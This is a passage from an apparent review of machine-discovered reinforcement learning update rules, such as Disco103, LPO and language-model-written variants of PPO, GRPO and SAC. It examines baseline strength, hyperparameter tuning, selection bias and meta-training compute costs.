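One defence of Disco103 is that these tests were too small for it. Oh and colleagues say that the rule generalises to agents with more parameters and more data than those in the search, but they do not claim this for smaller ones. Gaspard allowed each agent 4 million decisions, or about 16 million Atari frames, less than a tenth of what DeepMind allowed. A network with two layers of 64 units also has little capacity for the 600-number predictions the rule relies on.

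Some results fit this defence. Disco103's score on Qbert rose from 327 after 500,000 steps to 874 after 4 million, and its return in navigation exceeded MAPPO's only in the longer runs. But short training cannot be the whole explanation, because the rule learned Catch and made good early progress on MinAtar's Breakout in under half a million steps.

The worst failure was on the full Atari version of Pong, where Luo trained 30 agents and none improved by even two points. After a million steps, the first layer of the network no longer responded to any of 18 test screens, and more training would probably not have reactivated its neurons. DeepMind's search included Pong, which suggests that the problem was Luo's settings or network rather than the game, but a default method should not fail this easily.

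The defence therefore protects DeepMind's published claim, which concerns large agents with long training, but it does not help the case for replacing PPO. Many practitioners train small networks for a few million steps and need a method that works at that scale without special care. If Disco103 works well only at DeepMind's scale, it is a specialist tool that does not meet their needs.

A university group could afford to check DeepMind's Crafter result on Craftax-Classic. The test would compare Disco103 with a tuned PPO on this held-out task, using the same network and number of steps for both.

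## Update rules written by language models

The searches behind Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO), OPEN and DiscoRL all adjust the weights of a neural network. A language model can instead write an update rule as ordinary code, usually by revising an existing algorithm based on earlier scores. The result is often a few readable lines that can be pasted into a training program, which makes it a better candidate for a default than a learned network. Language models have repeatedly improved on the algorithms they were given, but the largest gains came when the starting code was weak.

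### Proposals against evolved networks

In 2025, Goldie and colleagues compared several methods of searching for the same algorithms. They evolved a neural network for most of the algorithms, and then gave the same task to o3-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI. The model started from a hand-designed algorithm and a short description of every input it could use.

For each evolved network, the researchers also trained two copies to reproduce its outputs on artificial inputs, one the same size as the original and one with layers half as wide. When the algorithm was simple enough, they used a program that evolves mathematical expressions to copy it into a formula. This step automates what Lu and colleagues did by hand when they derived Discovered Policy Optimisation from LPO.

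For LPO's drift function, o3-mini's proposals did significantly worse than the evolved network and its copies on the tasks used in the search, but better than all of them on held-out tasks. The searches on Ant and on MinAtar produced similar proposals, both close to PPO. That explains the pattern, since PPO works on a wide range of tasks and a near copy should too.

This result may weaken the case for learned rules, because if a slight revision of PPO generalises better than an evolved network, plain PPO may too. Goldie and colleagues did not design their experiment to settle this. They compared search methods with one another and scaled every return by the evolved network's return.

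The result was similar for the full version of OPEN, which has a recurrent memory. Starting from Adam, o3-mini produced an optimizer that did better on held-out tasks than the evolved one. However, its best proposal came early in the search and was nearly Adam. The only extra information it used was a parameter's layer, to vary the learning rate. Later proposals that used more of OPEN's inputs performed much worse. The near-Adam optimizer also had a learning rate tuned for Adam in each test environment, while the evolved one ran without tuning.

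In a version of OPEN without memory, o3-mini started from plain gradient descent and failed outright. Many of its proposals crashed, although the prompt gave the shape and range of every input. The formula copies also failed, settling on almost constant outputs. o3-mini could not be used on Learned Policy Gradient because that algorithm's free predictions have no hand-designed counterpart to start from.

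o3-mini's clearest win was on a simpler optimizer that takes only the parameter, its gradient and running averages of the gradient as input, where it was well ahead on both familiar and held-out tasks. The competition was weak, though, because the evolved version did not learn at all on Ant. The o3-mini optimizer also again had the advantage of a tuned learning rate.

Goldie and colleagues conclude that a language model is a good choice when the inputs are few or easy to understand, there is a good algorithm to start from, and the user can tune the result. Searching with a language model also takes only tens of proposals, compared with the 30,000 programs tested in the search that found Lion. But each finding is based on a single search per algorithm and training set.

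### Revising algorithms that already work

Later systems give the model more attempts and better records of what it has tried. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called POISE. It starts from GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares a language model's answers with one another. POISE selects an earlier algorithm from an archive, using a formula that weighs performance, diversity and the prospect of further gains. Gemini 3 Pro then proposes a change to that algorithm, writes the code and checks that the code matches the proposal. After training, Gemini writes a note on why the change helped or hurt, which it can use in later proposals.

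Each candidate trained the same small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on 5,000 mathematics problems with fixed settings. Xia and colleagues tested 64 algorithms, counting GRPO itself, so the search covered 63 variants. The table compares the best of them with GRPO:

| Test | Weight | GRPO | Best variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.20 | 50.0 | 53.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.20 | 26.7 | 43.3 |
| AMC | 0.15 | 84.3 | 88.0 |
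| MATH-500 | 0.15 | 72.4 | 73.6 |
| Minerva | 0.15 | 24.6 | 24.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 0.15 | 35.4 | 35.3 |
| Weighted score | | 47.8 | 52.5 |

Most of the improvement comes from AIME 2025, a competition with 30 questions. The model trained with GRPO solved eight, and the model trained with the best variant solved 13. Those five extra questions account for 3.3 of the 4.6 points gained in the weighted score. A question on this test counts as solved if any of 32 randomly sampled answers is correct, so luck affects the count. The variant was no better than GRPO on Minerva and OlympiadBench.

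The same weighted score also guided the search, so the winning variant was selected and evaluated on the same tests. Picking the best of 63 noisy results tends to overstate the gain. In their main results, Xia and colleagues compare the variants only with GRPO, not with hand-designed revisions of it such as DAPO, which their paper cites. Their experiment shows that a language model can find plausible changes to GRPO without help, but results from a single 1.5-billion-parameter model are limited evidence for recommending any of them.

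*RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applies the approach to agents trained from scratch. It starts from PPO, DQN and Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a hand-designed method that learns from stored experience and is popular for simulated robots. A language model, which the paper does not name, rewrites up to five functions. These functions encode the agent's observations, set the targets for its value estimates, define the losses for the value and policy networks, and add exploration bonuses. The model first changes one function at a time and then several together.

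Each search covers about 230 working candidates for one task. Every candidate gets one run of 50,000 steps, and the better ones get two runs of 200,000. The five best then get three runs each of a million steps. This takes about 87 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 1,330 for training every candidate in full.

The drawback of this saving, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that the first round discards algorithms that start slowly but finish well. OPEN and the time-aware version of LPO often learned this way, so a similar search could have discarded them.

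The evolved programs had higher average returns than their starting code on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. The median gain was 39.8% for SAC on 17 tasks, 83.6% for PPO on five and 32.1% for DQN on four.

### The baseline behind the 39.8%

These percentages depend on the code that the search started from. Li and colleagues wrote their own version of SAC, which reached a return of 5,094 on the robot task HalfCheetah after a million steps. When they ran a widely used public version from CleanRL, a collection of reference implementations, with the same network size, settings and number of steps, it reached 11,002. Details of the code alone therefore more than doubled the return.

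To their credit, Li and colleagues then repeated the search from public code on all nine tasks for which they had a public version. The table gives the average returns:

| Task | Own SAC | Evolved from own SAC | Public SAC | Evolved from public SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah run | 302 | 647 | 713 | 856 |
| Walker walk | 680 | 971 | 968 | 973 |
| Walker run | 488 | 586 | 753 | 773 |
| Quadruped walk | 932 | 940 | 925 | 941 |
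| HalfCheetah | 5,094 | 9,054 | 11,002 | 11,065 |
| Hopper | 2,475 | 2,781 | 2,361 | 2,833 |
| Walker2d | 3,883 | 5,430 | 4,672 | 4,690 |
| Ant | 3,733 | 3,786 | 4,075 | 5,189 |
| Humanoid | 4,999 | 5,281 | 5,166 | 5,644 |

On these nine tasks, the median gain was 20.1% when the search started from the team's own code and 2.6% when it started from the public code. On HalfCheetah, the search raised the return of the team's code by 78%, from 5,094 to 9,054, still well below the unmodified public version's return. The programs evolved from the team's code beat the unmodified public version on five tasks and lost on four, with a median difference of 0.4%. Much of the language model's improvement therefore made up for a weak initial implementation.

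The smaller gain is probably not all noise. All nine differences are positive, which would happen about once in 500 tries if each were equally likely to be positive or negative. But six of the nine are smaller than the combined variation between runs. Ant is the most promising case, with a gain of 27%, but even there each average comes from only three runs.

The largest improvements are also the least reliable. Li and colleagues report a 141-fold improvement on a task in which a robot arm picks up and places an object. The three runs of the evolved program scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, compared with an average of 6.8 for the starting code, so one agent learned the task and two did not. Finding a program that sometimes succeeds where SAC always failed is useful, but a ratio to a score near zero is a poor measure of how much better the program is.

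The 83.6% gain for PPO fails the first test of displacement, which requires a tuned PPO and held-out tasks. Li and colleagues did not repeat the PPO search from public code. They ran PPO with budgets and settings carried over from SAC, and they say that tuning for PPO would give better results. The search also produced a separate program for each task and scored it on that same task.

### What the models changed

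The programs may be more useful than their scores. The most common change was to the value network's loss. The starting versions use squared error, which lets large errors dominate because an error of 10 produces a gradient ten times as large as an error of 1. The evolved programs usually replace it with something like the Huber loss, which limits the effect of large errors. With a threshold of 1, errors of 1 and 10 produce equally large gradients. Li and colleagues found a change of this kind in 16 of the 17 best programs for SAC, all five for PPO and three of the four for DQN.

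Another frequent change concerns SAC's two value networks. SAC uses the lower of their estimates to avoid overestimating returns, so if the networks predict 10 and 14, it uses 10. Many evolved programs instead mix the lower estimate with the average, which is 12 here, and shift the balance during training. On walking and running tasks they start near the average and move towards the lower estimate, while on manipulation and driving tasks they do the opposite. Li and colleagues say that nobody had proposed such a schedule for SAC before.

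Most of the ingredients are familiar, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. DQN used the Huber loss in 2015, and the logarithmic compression of observations that appears in 11 of the 17 SAC programs resembles one in DreamerV3, a hand-designed method from 2023. Separate searches reached the same changes, which Li and colleagues take as evidence that the changes are generally useful. That is plausible, but the searches all relied on a language model presumably trained on the same literature, so they would tend to try the same well-known ideas even if better ones were available.

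Tests on other tasks are more convincing. Li and colleagues ran four SAC programs on eight tasks each, none of which the program had evolved on. Two programs beat a fixed baseline on seven tasks, and a third beat it on six. The fourth, from an early search on Walker2d, beat it on only two. That program contained fixed step counts that suited its original task, while one of the programs that transferred well set its schedules as fractions of the training run.

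If changes like the Huber loss hold up, practitioners can add them to PPO or SAC one line at a time. A language model's discoveries could then spread widely without replacing either algorithm.

### Searching without the standard parts

*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson, March 2026) describes an evolutionary search in which a language model writes the complete learning procedure. To push the model away from known algorithms, the prompts forbid it to combine a policy with a learned value function or to use later value estimates to improve earlier ones. PPO, SAC and DQN all rely on at least one of these techniques. The agent's network and the Adam optimizer stay fixed.

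The search keeps several separate populations of algorithms. The language model either rewrites one meaningful part of an algorithm or combines two algorithms. For combining, the program favours pairs that score well but have different code. It tests each candidate by training 25 agents, five on each of five tasks. Sygkounas and colleagues ran the search for ten generations, twice with GPT-5.2 and twice with Claude 4.5 Opus. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.2's best algorithms scored 0.65 to 0.69, while Claude's scored 0.37 to 0.47.

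The two best algorithms, called CG-FPD and DF-CWP-CP, both learn a model of the environment and use it to look a few steps ahead. CG-FPD makes short plans and trains the policy to imitate them. DF-CWP-CP adjusts the policy by differentiating through the predicted future. The table gives the average of each agent's best result during training. Higher is better throughout, and a dash means that this version of SAC does not apply:

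| Task | Used in the search | PPO | SAC | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | Yes | 500 | – | 500 | 500 |
| LunarLander | Yes | 247 | – | 241 | 261 |
| MountainCar | Yes | −128 | – | −106 | −109 |
| Acrobot | Yes | −64 | – | −91 | −79 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 1,579 | 4,989 | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Reacher | No | −3.2 | −2.1 | −2.7 | −5.4 |
| Swimmer | No | 95 | 88 | 248 | 220 |
| Inverted Pendulum | No | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
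| Walker2d | No | 3,163 | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |
| Pusher | No | −25.5 | −25.5 | −27.2 | −39.9 |

Each new algorithm beat PPO on four tasks, lost on four and tied on two. On the five held-out tasks, CG-FPD won two and lost two, while DF-CWP-CP won one and lost three. SAC beat both on four of the six tasks where it applies. On Swimmer, however, both new algorithms scored more than twice as much as PPO or SAC.

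Even these mixed results overstate how well the new algorithms perform. After the search, Sygkounas and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to propose a range for each of the new algorithms' internal settings, tried random combinations, and reported the best result for each task. They used networks of the same size for PPO and SAC, but don't mention similar tuning when describing the comparison. Scoring each agent at its best point in training also favors algorithms that peak and then decline, which the learning curves show the new ones often did. A user could save the best version of an agent, but would have to keep testing throughout training to find it.

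The SAC baseline also looks weak. It scored 4,989 on HalfCheetah, less than half of what Li and colleagues got from the public code in the same million steps, even though Sygkounas and colleagues counted each agent's best result. They also cite a report of about 12,750 for strong baselines on an earlier version of the task. The comparison leaves out the natural rival, a hand-designed method that plans with a learned model, as MuZero does.

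An algorithm without a value function could match PPO on half a dozen tasks, which is still notable. When the researchers added a value estimate to CG-FPD's planner, its best scores fell on all three tasks with reported results, although the agents varied less from run to run. The ban on standard parts led the model to a different family of known ideas, and Sygkounas and colleagues describe the rules they found as new combinations of existing mechanisms rather than fundamentally new kinds of update.

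### Writing components from an empty file

The results above are each system's best discoveries, so they give little idea of how often a language model produces a good algorithm. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Its generator, DiscoGen, removes chosen parts of a working training program, and an agent built on a language model has to write replacements. In one example, the agent writes a loss function and a network for reinforcement learning. It can test its code on Ant and the MinAtar game Freeway, but its final score comes from two environments it never sees, Pusher and Craftax.

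DiscoBench is a fixed selection of these tasks from 14 areas of machine learning, five of which concern reinforcement learning. In most tasks the agent replaces one component, but in one task per area it replaces all of them. The agent usually gets a file that specifies only the inputs and outputs. Goldie and colleagues tested three models, with three attempts per task and up to 24 hours per attempt. They compared the results with the original program, which in the standard single-agent reinforcement learning tasks is an implementation of PPO.

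The table uses Elo ratings, which come from chess and summarise how often each competitor beats the others:

| Algorithm's author | Working code, one component | Working code, all components | Elo on tasks seen | Elo on held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original program | – | – | 1,129 | 1,144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.3% | 40.5% | 1,031 | 998 |
| Devstral 2 | 55.2% | 39.3% | 948 | 928 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 59.5% | 17.8% | 892 | 931 |

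None of the models came close to the original program overall. On the usual Elo scale, the ratings imply that the original would beat DeepSeek-V3.2 in about 70% of comparisons on held-out tasks and about 64% on tasks the agent had seen. Part of DeepSeek's performance therefore did not carry over to new tasks. Goldie and colleagues left failed attempts out of comparisons with the original, so failures do not explain the gap. They also reran the single-component tasks, where their budget allowed, until each model had three working solutions, and still no model's rating passed the original's.

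These ratings cover all 14 areas, so they measure skill at reinforcement learning only indirectly. To measure it directly, Goldie and colleagues tested all 63 combinations of six components in the PPO program. All three models produced working code less often when they had to write more of the components. Across DiscoBench as a whole, the agents sometimes beat the original on individual tasks, but more often they wrote valid code that performed worse. Many failures were syntax errors or code that only worked with the data sizes of the tasks the agent had seen.

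On a set of quick tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 produced working code 92.4% of the time when given the existing components to edit, compared with 75.4% when it started from empty files. The edited versions also performed better, but they often stayed close to the original, as o3-mini's proposals had stayed close to PPO and Adam.

All three models date from 2025, and Goldie and colleagues chose open ones because of cost and reproducibility. The low success rates are therefore a poor guide to what the strongest models of late 2026 could do, especially since the choice of model mattered so much in Sygkounas and colleagues' search. Better models should at least make fewer syntax errors, but it is unclear whether they would also write algorithms that beat PPO on unseen tasks. Goldie and colleagues call for tests with better models and agents to see how far current systems can go.

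## How strong the baselines were and how much the benchmarks cover

How much a win over PPO shows depends on which implementation of PPO the new rule beat. The 2017 PPO paper gives a formula and a short list of settings, but a working program involves dozens of other decisions, some of which change the score more than switching algorithms does. In RLDiscover, for example, public code for Soft Actor-Critic (SAC) scored twice as high on HalfCheetah as the team's own. Several studies have measured the same effect in PPO.

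### One name, many programs

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) compared OpenAI's PPO program with TRPO, the 2015 method that PPO simplified. TRPO directly limits the KL divergence between the old and new policies, which takes more computation. The PPO program had nine features that the TRPO program lacked and that the 2017 PPO paper left out or mentioned only in passing. They included scaling the rewards, lowering Adam's learning rate during training and setting the networks' starting weights in a particular way.

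These features don't depend on clipping, so the researchers could remove them from PPO and add them to TRPO. The table gives average rewards on three MuJoCo robots, with at least 80 agents behind each number:

| Algorithm | Extra features | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Standard set | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO | None | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping | Best set found | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
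| TRPO | None | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO | Best set found | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

On Hopper, full PPO beat plain TRPO by 470 points, but clipping explains little of that lead, because PPO led by only 99 points when neither had the features and by 47 when both did. On Humanoid, TRPO with the features beat PPO, although the comparison is slightly uneven because Engstrom and colleagues searched for TRPO's best set of features but gave PPO the standard set.

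PPO without clipping came close to ordinary PPO on Hopper, matched it on Humanoid and fell behind on Walker2d. Its best learning rates were five to seven and a half times smaller than ordinary PPO's, so shorter steps probably made up for some of the missing clipping. Learnt Policy Optimisation (LPO) changes only the penalty that clipping provides. Since retuned PPO did about as well without that penalty on Hopper and Humanoid, ordinary tuning may help as much there as a better penalty.

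OpenAI's own program has also changed over time. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a guide to reproducing PPO, gives the scores of three successive versions on the Atari game Breakout as 274.8, 114.3 and 409.3. A new rule that scored 350 would beat the result in the 2017 paper but lose to the latest version. Of the 37 details, 13 apply to every task, and the rest concern Atari, continuous actions, recurrent networks or actions with several parts. One of the 13 is a change to Adam that the 2017 paper does not mention. The program replaces the constant 10⁻⁸ in Adam's formula with 10⁻⁵, which shortens the steps for parameters with very small gradients.

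The differences between libraries are larger. Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, ran five popular PPO programs on 56 Atari games with matching settings, training five agents per game. Half of the agents outscored a professional human tester in three of the programs, but fewer than 15% did in the other two. The developers of one weak program traced its low scores to a misleading code example in their repository, so a researcher who followed that example would have had a PPO baseline that was easy to beat.

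The three strong programs performed about equally well overall but differed significantly on nine games. Different limits on episode length explained three of these differences. On Atlantis, OpenAI's program averaged 2.1 million points, while the other two scored about 0.9 million. When Hundal and colleagues gave OpenAI's program the same limit as the others, its average fell to 0.85 million. They also used a different program to repeat part of an earlier study of DDPG, another reinforcement learning algorithm, and two of the three conclusions they checked changed.

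Such differences matter less when both rules run in the same program. Janssens (2025), in *How Stable are Baselines*, tested PPO, SAC and a third algorithm in three libraries. The algorithms ranked mostly the same across libraries when the settings matched, but not when each library used its own defaults. Lu and colleagues compared LPO with PPO inside one program, and Goldie and colleagues did the same for OPEN and Adam, so their results largely avoid this problem. It remains in DiscoRL's comparisons with published scores, except the one with IMPALA on NetHack.

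### What tuning is worth

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020), in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?*, implemented more than 50 design choices in one program and trained over 250,000 agents on five MuJoCo robots. One of the most important choices, which papers rarely mention, was to start the policy's last layer with much smaller weights, so that the agent's first actions hardly depend on what it observes. This raised performance on Humanoid by 66%.

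Andrychowicz and colleagues compared PPO's objective with five others, scoring each by roughly the result of trying 20 random settings and keeping the best. PPO came first on four robots and was among the best on the fifth, so a tuned PPO is a strong baseline on these tasks. Adam and RMSProp performed similarly.

The study also raises doubts about two of the machine-made improvements. Entropy bonuses brought no significant gain except on HalfCheetah, perhaps because the careful starting weights already made the agents explore enough. LPO's agents explore more than PPO's, so part of LPO's benefit might disappear with such weights. The Huber loss did worse than squared error on all five robots, yet all five of RLDiscover's best PPO programs use a loss of this kind. It may help only when other parts of the program are badly tuned, so it is worth testing in a well-tuned PPO before adopting it.

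A rule can also win because it gains more from tuning, which is no help to people who don't tune. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, defined an algorithm's sensitivity as

$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\max_h \Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_h \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\Gamma(e,h)$$

Here E is the set of tasks, and Γ(e, h) is the algorithm's score on task e with settings h, scaled to make the tasks comparable. The first term is the average score when each task uses its own best settings, and the second is the best average score when all tasks share the same settings. Suppose one group of settings scores 0.9 and 0.3 on two tasks, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. Tuning for each task gives an average of 0.85, and the best shared settings give 0.65, so the sensitivity is 0.20.

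Adkins and colleagues measured sensitivity to settings for PPO and six modified versions, using 625 combinations of settings on five Brax robots and 4.3 million runs in total. None of the modifications both improved the tuned score and reduced sensitivity. All three ways of normalising advantages raised the score and sensitivity, and in two cases sensitivity rose more. Whether one of these versions ranked above plain PPO depended on how many settings the researchers tuned for each task. Disco103 might do well on this measure, since tuning barely changed its results in Luo and Li's tests.

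LPO's results on Brax also depend on how good the simulator's default PPO settings were. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) came closest to checking this in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*. They gave several automatic tuning methods the equivalent of 16 or 64 training runs to tune PPO on Ant, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. With 16 runs, the best tuner, DEHB, had an average rank of 1.3, compared with 1.7 for the existing hand-tuned settings. With 64 runs, the ranks were 1.0 and 1.3. Random search did worse than the hand-tuned settings, so more tuning doesn't guarantee a stronger baseline.

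Lu and colleagues list these three robots among the four on which Discovered Policy Optimisation beat PPO. Some of that lead might disappear if PPO were tuned with DEHB, but ranks don't show how much. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of Discovered Policy Optimisation with DEHB-tuned PPO, or one in which a retuned PPO closes the gap claimed for DiscoRL.

### The dispute over fair settings

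Researchers who put a new rule into a PPO program usually keep PPO's other settings, as Lu and colleagues did with LPO. This puts the new rule at a disadvantage. *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) adds a new component to several existing algorithms and also mostly keeps each algorithm's network and tuned settings, adjusting only two new ones. A win under these conditions may understate what the new method can do.

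The opposite objection is that searching for a rule is itself tuning. LPO's search took thousands of runs, while DEHB improved on PPO's hand-tuned settings with only 16 runs per robot.

A brief check of the defaults does not answer this objection. *Delightful Policy Gradient* (2026) reports testing clipping ranges from 0.01 to 100 on one simple task, in which a cart swings up a pole. No value was clearly better than 0.2, so the researchers used 0.2 throughout. But Andrychowicz and colleagues found that 0.1 or 0.5 worked better on some robots, and Eimer and colleagues found that the clipping range could determine whether an agent learned the Ant task at all.

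*Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation* (2026) takes a more careful approach. It reuses published settings when a task has them, and searches for settings automatically when there are none or when the published ones fail to reproduce the published score.

Both objections are valid, and the right comparison depends on the decision. Someone choosing between two finished rules for a new task needs to know how they compare on that task after equal tuning. The resources used to discover the rule and the years of human work behind PPO do not matter for that choice. A laboratory deciding whether to run a search should ask how well PPO would perform if the same amount of computing went into tuning it.

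Tuning does not always make PPO work well. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) tested PPO for training language models, trying 16 combinations of learning rate and a penalty for answers that never end. PPO remained very sensitive to its settings and did not perform well on all three datasets. The paper promotes a rival method, but it also refers readers to other groups that had made PPO work.

### The best of thirty

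Unequal effort also distorts results through luck. Suppose a search produces 30 candidate rules that are all equally good, and the researchers score each one once. If the noise in the scores is normally distributed, the highest-scoring candidate will look, on average, about 2.04 standard deviations better than it is.

The number is close to 2 because the best of 30 scores is as likely to be more than 2 s above the mean as less. The chance that all 30 scores stay below some level is the chance for one score raised to the 30th power. For this to be one half, each score must have a 97.7% chance of staying below the level, which on a bell curve is 2 s above the mean. The average of the best score is slightly higher, at 2.04 s above the mean.

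If every candidate has a true return of 5,000 and s is 300, the winner will score about 5,612 on average, 12% more than it would average in new runs. Averaging five runs per candidate reduces this overestimate to 0.91 s, or about 274 points. Testing more candidates increases it. POISE tested 63 GRPO variants, and with that many equally good candidates and one run each, the overestimate would be about 2.3 s.

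Tuning PPO produces the same error. If the researchers also try 10 equally good settings for PPO and report the best score, PPO will look 1.54 s better than it is. The new rule will still have a false lead of 0.5 s because it had 30 attempts to PPO's 10. Real candidates differ in quality, so part of a winner's lead is usually genuine, but the scores used to pick the winner can't show how much.

Real errors can be much larger than the bell curve suggests. When Eimer and colleagues used DEHB to tune PPO on Acrobot, with one run per candidate, the chosen settings had an average return of −71 during tuning but −341 with new random seeds (the numbers that fix the chance events in a run). Tuning with three seeds per candidate improved random search's result on new seeds from −137 to −99 but did not help DEHB.

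The remedy is to choose settings on one set of seeds, report results on fresh ones and give both methods the same tuning budget. This need not take many runs. Eimer and colleagues used budgets of 16 and 64 runs, compared with the 810 that another team had used to tune one ProcGen method by grid search. Luo and Li came closest to this remedy, tuning both Disco103 and MAPPO, the multi-agent version of PPO. Fresh seeds remove the advantage a method gains when its settings are picked on lucky seeds, but testing whether a rule generalises requires held-out tasks.

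### The cases side by side

The table compares the main rules that researchers tested on agents trained from scratch. Language models generated RLDiscover's programs and the last pair, CG-FPD and DF-CWP-CP.

| Rule | Tasks used in the search | Held-out tasks | Actions | Runs per task | Source of the baseline's settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPO and its formula | Ant | Seven Brax tasks, four MinAtar games | Continuous and discrete | 10 | Simulator's defaults on Brax; tuned by Lu and colleagues on MinAtar |
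| Time-aware LPO | MinAtar's Space Invaders | Other MinAtar games, Brax | Continuous and discrete | 3 | PureJaxRL, a program by Lu |
| OPEN, general version | Random gridworlds | Six kinds of gridworld and maze, Craftax-Classic | Discrete | 64 on gridworlds and mazes | Adam tuned by Goldie and colleagues on gridworlds, and separately on Craftax-Classic |
| Celo2 | Four image-classification tasks | Three games, probably from MinAtar | Discrete | 5 | Learning rate tuned by Moudgil and colleagues |
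| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban | Discrete | 2 on ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Mostly earlier publications |
| Disco103 | Atari, ProcGen, DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban | Discrete | 2 on the training benchmarks | Mostly earlier publications |
| RLDiscover's programs | One task per search | Eight tasks for each of four SAC programs | Continuous and discrete | 3 on the original task | Li and colleagues, with SAC's settings carried over to PPO |
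| CG-FPD and DF-CWP-CP | Four classic control tasks, HalfCheetah | Five MuJoCo tasks | Continuous and discrete | 5 during the search | Sygkounas and colleagues, who describe no tuning of PPO |

The researchers tested a rule on held-out tasks against a baseline they had tuned for those tasks in only three of these cases. Celo2 matched its baseline and OPEN did slightly worse than its own, so the best evidence that a learned rule can beat a tuned PPO on new tasks is LPO's win on four very small MinAtar games.

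The rules also share many of their test tasks. LPO was tested on the same four MinAtar games that OPEN was trained on in a separate experiment, and three of them probably appear in Celo2's tests. Brax and MuJoCo both include Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid and Walker2d, so success in several papers can mean repeated success on the same few problems. Small selections can also hide differences between methods. Hundal and colleagues calculate that a well-known set of reduced Atari benchmarks would have missed the differences they found on six games.

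Some tasks are too hard to show differences between the methods. All five PPO programs in Hundal and colleagues' study failed on Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare. A rule that solved this game would be able to do something PPO could not, but the IQM could fail to reflect that success.

### Robots and language models

Nobody tested any of the rules in the table on a physical robot. Andrychowicz and colleagues list four-legged walking, driving and handling objects with a robot hand among reinforcement learning's successes, so simulated bodies cover only part of what people use these methods for. Brax can run 2,048 simulated copies of a robot at once and train PPO in about a minute, according to the ICLR Blog Track. A laboratory with one real robot collects data far more slowly and must also deal with worn parts, delayed sensor readings and the risk of damage in a fall. A drift function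 that works well with Brax's huge batches may not work well with so little data.

Language-model training is missing from the table too. POISE and *Beyond KL Divergence* searched for rules in this setting, but the rules found on games and simulated robots have no published results there. PPO also has to be set up differently for language models. Huang, Liu and Von Werra (2024), in *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, examined OpenAI's 2019 code for training language models from human feedback and found another set of important details that people often overlook. In *Direct Advantage Regression*, the best learning rate for PPO was 0.000003, a hundredth of the usual value for simulated robots. Models trained with PPO in that paper also tended to write overly long answers, and needed the extra penalty to finish them. Ant and Breakout have no comparable problem, so a search on those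 tasks could not have selected rules for handling it.

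## What meta-training costs and when it pays back

Finding a new rule or optimizer takes anywhere from a few hours on one GPU to thousands of months of chip time. Whether a search is worth that compute depends on how much the result saves in each later training run and how many people use it. The compute used in the search is usually easy to find in the papers, but the saving per run rarely is.

### The costs side by side

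The table lists the searches from least to most compute, except that OPEN comes last because its number of runs is the only figure comparable with the others. TPUs are Google's chips for neural networks.

| Search | Hardware time | Complete training runs |
|---|---|---|
| Celo2 | 4.5 GPU-hours | – |
| RLDiscover, for one task | 87 GPU-hours | About 230 candidates, most of them stopped early |
| LPO | 4 V100 GPUs × 48 hours = 192 GPU-hours | 21,504 |
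| GREMLIN | 616 GPU-hours | – |
| LPO-Zero | 350 TPUv4i chips × 48 hours = 16,800 chip-hours | About 280,000 |
| Disco57 | 1,024 TPUv3 cores × 64 hours = 65,536 core-hours | Equivalent of 171 |
| Disco103 | 2,048 TPUv3 cores × 60 hours = 122,880 core-hours | – |
| VeLO | Over 4,000 TPU-months, or about 2.9 million TPU-hours | – |
| OPEN, for Breakout only | – | About 32,000 |

LPO's search tested 32 candidates in each of 672 generations, or 21,504 inner runs of 30 million steps each. For LPO-Zero, Lu and colleagues made about 400 updates, each combining 350 gradient estimates, and each estimate took two full PPO runs with opposite noise. LPO-Zero therefore used about 13 times as many runs as LPO but produced the worse rule.

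Core-hours, chip-hours and GPU-hours can't be compared directly. Disco57's search used 65,536 TPUv3 core-hours, which is 32,768 chip-hours because each chip has two cores. The amount of training done in an hour can also vary widely, even on the same chip. LPO's inner runs total 645 billion simulator steps in 192 GPU-hours. Disco57's search ran about 34 billion steps, assuming 200 million per training lifetime, but took far more hours because Atari agents have to process images with much larger networks.

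A faster GPU doesn't always make meta-training much faster. When Huang and colleagues repeated Celo2's meta-training, it took 5 hours and 11 minutes on an H100, a powerful data-centre GPU. They report that a cheaper GPU takes almost as long, because the training tasks are so small that most of the time is spent on moving data and on work outside the GPU.

Searches with language models take little compute, and Goldie and colleagues rate them as fast to run, while evolving a neural network is slow. However, their language-model optimizers need tuning, which shifts some of the work from the search to the users. RLDiscover's 87 GPU-hours also cover only training the candidates, not running the language model that writes them.

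### The break-even point

Suppose a search costs as much as C ordinary training runs, and the new rule saves a fraction s of each later run. The search has paid for itself after

$$N = \frac{C}{s}$$

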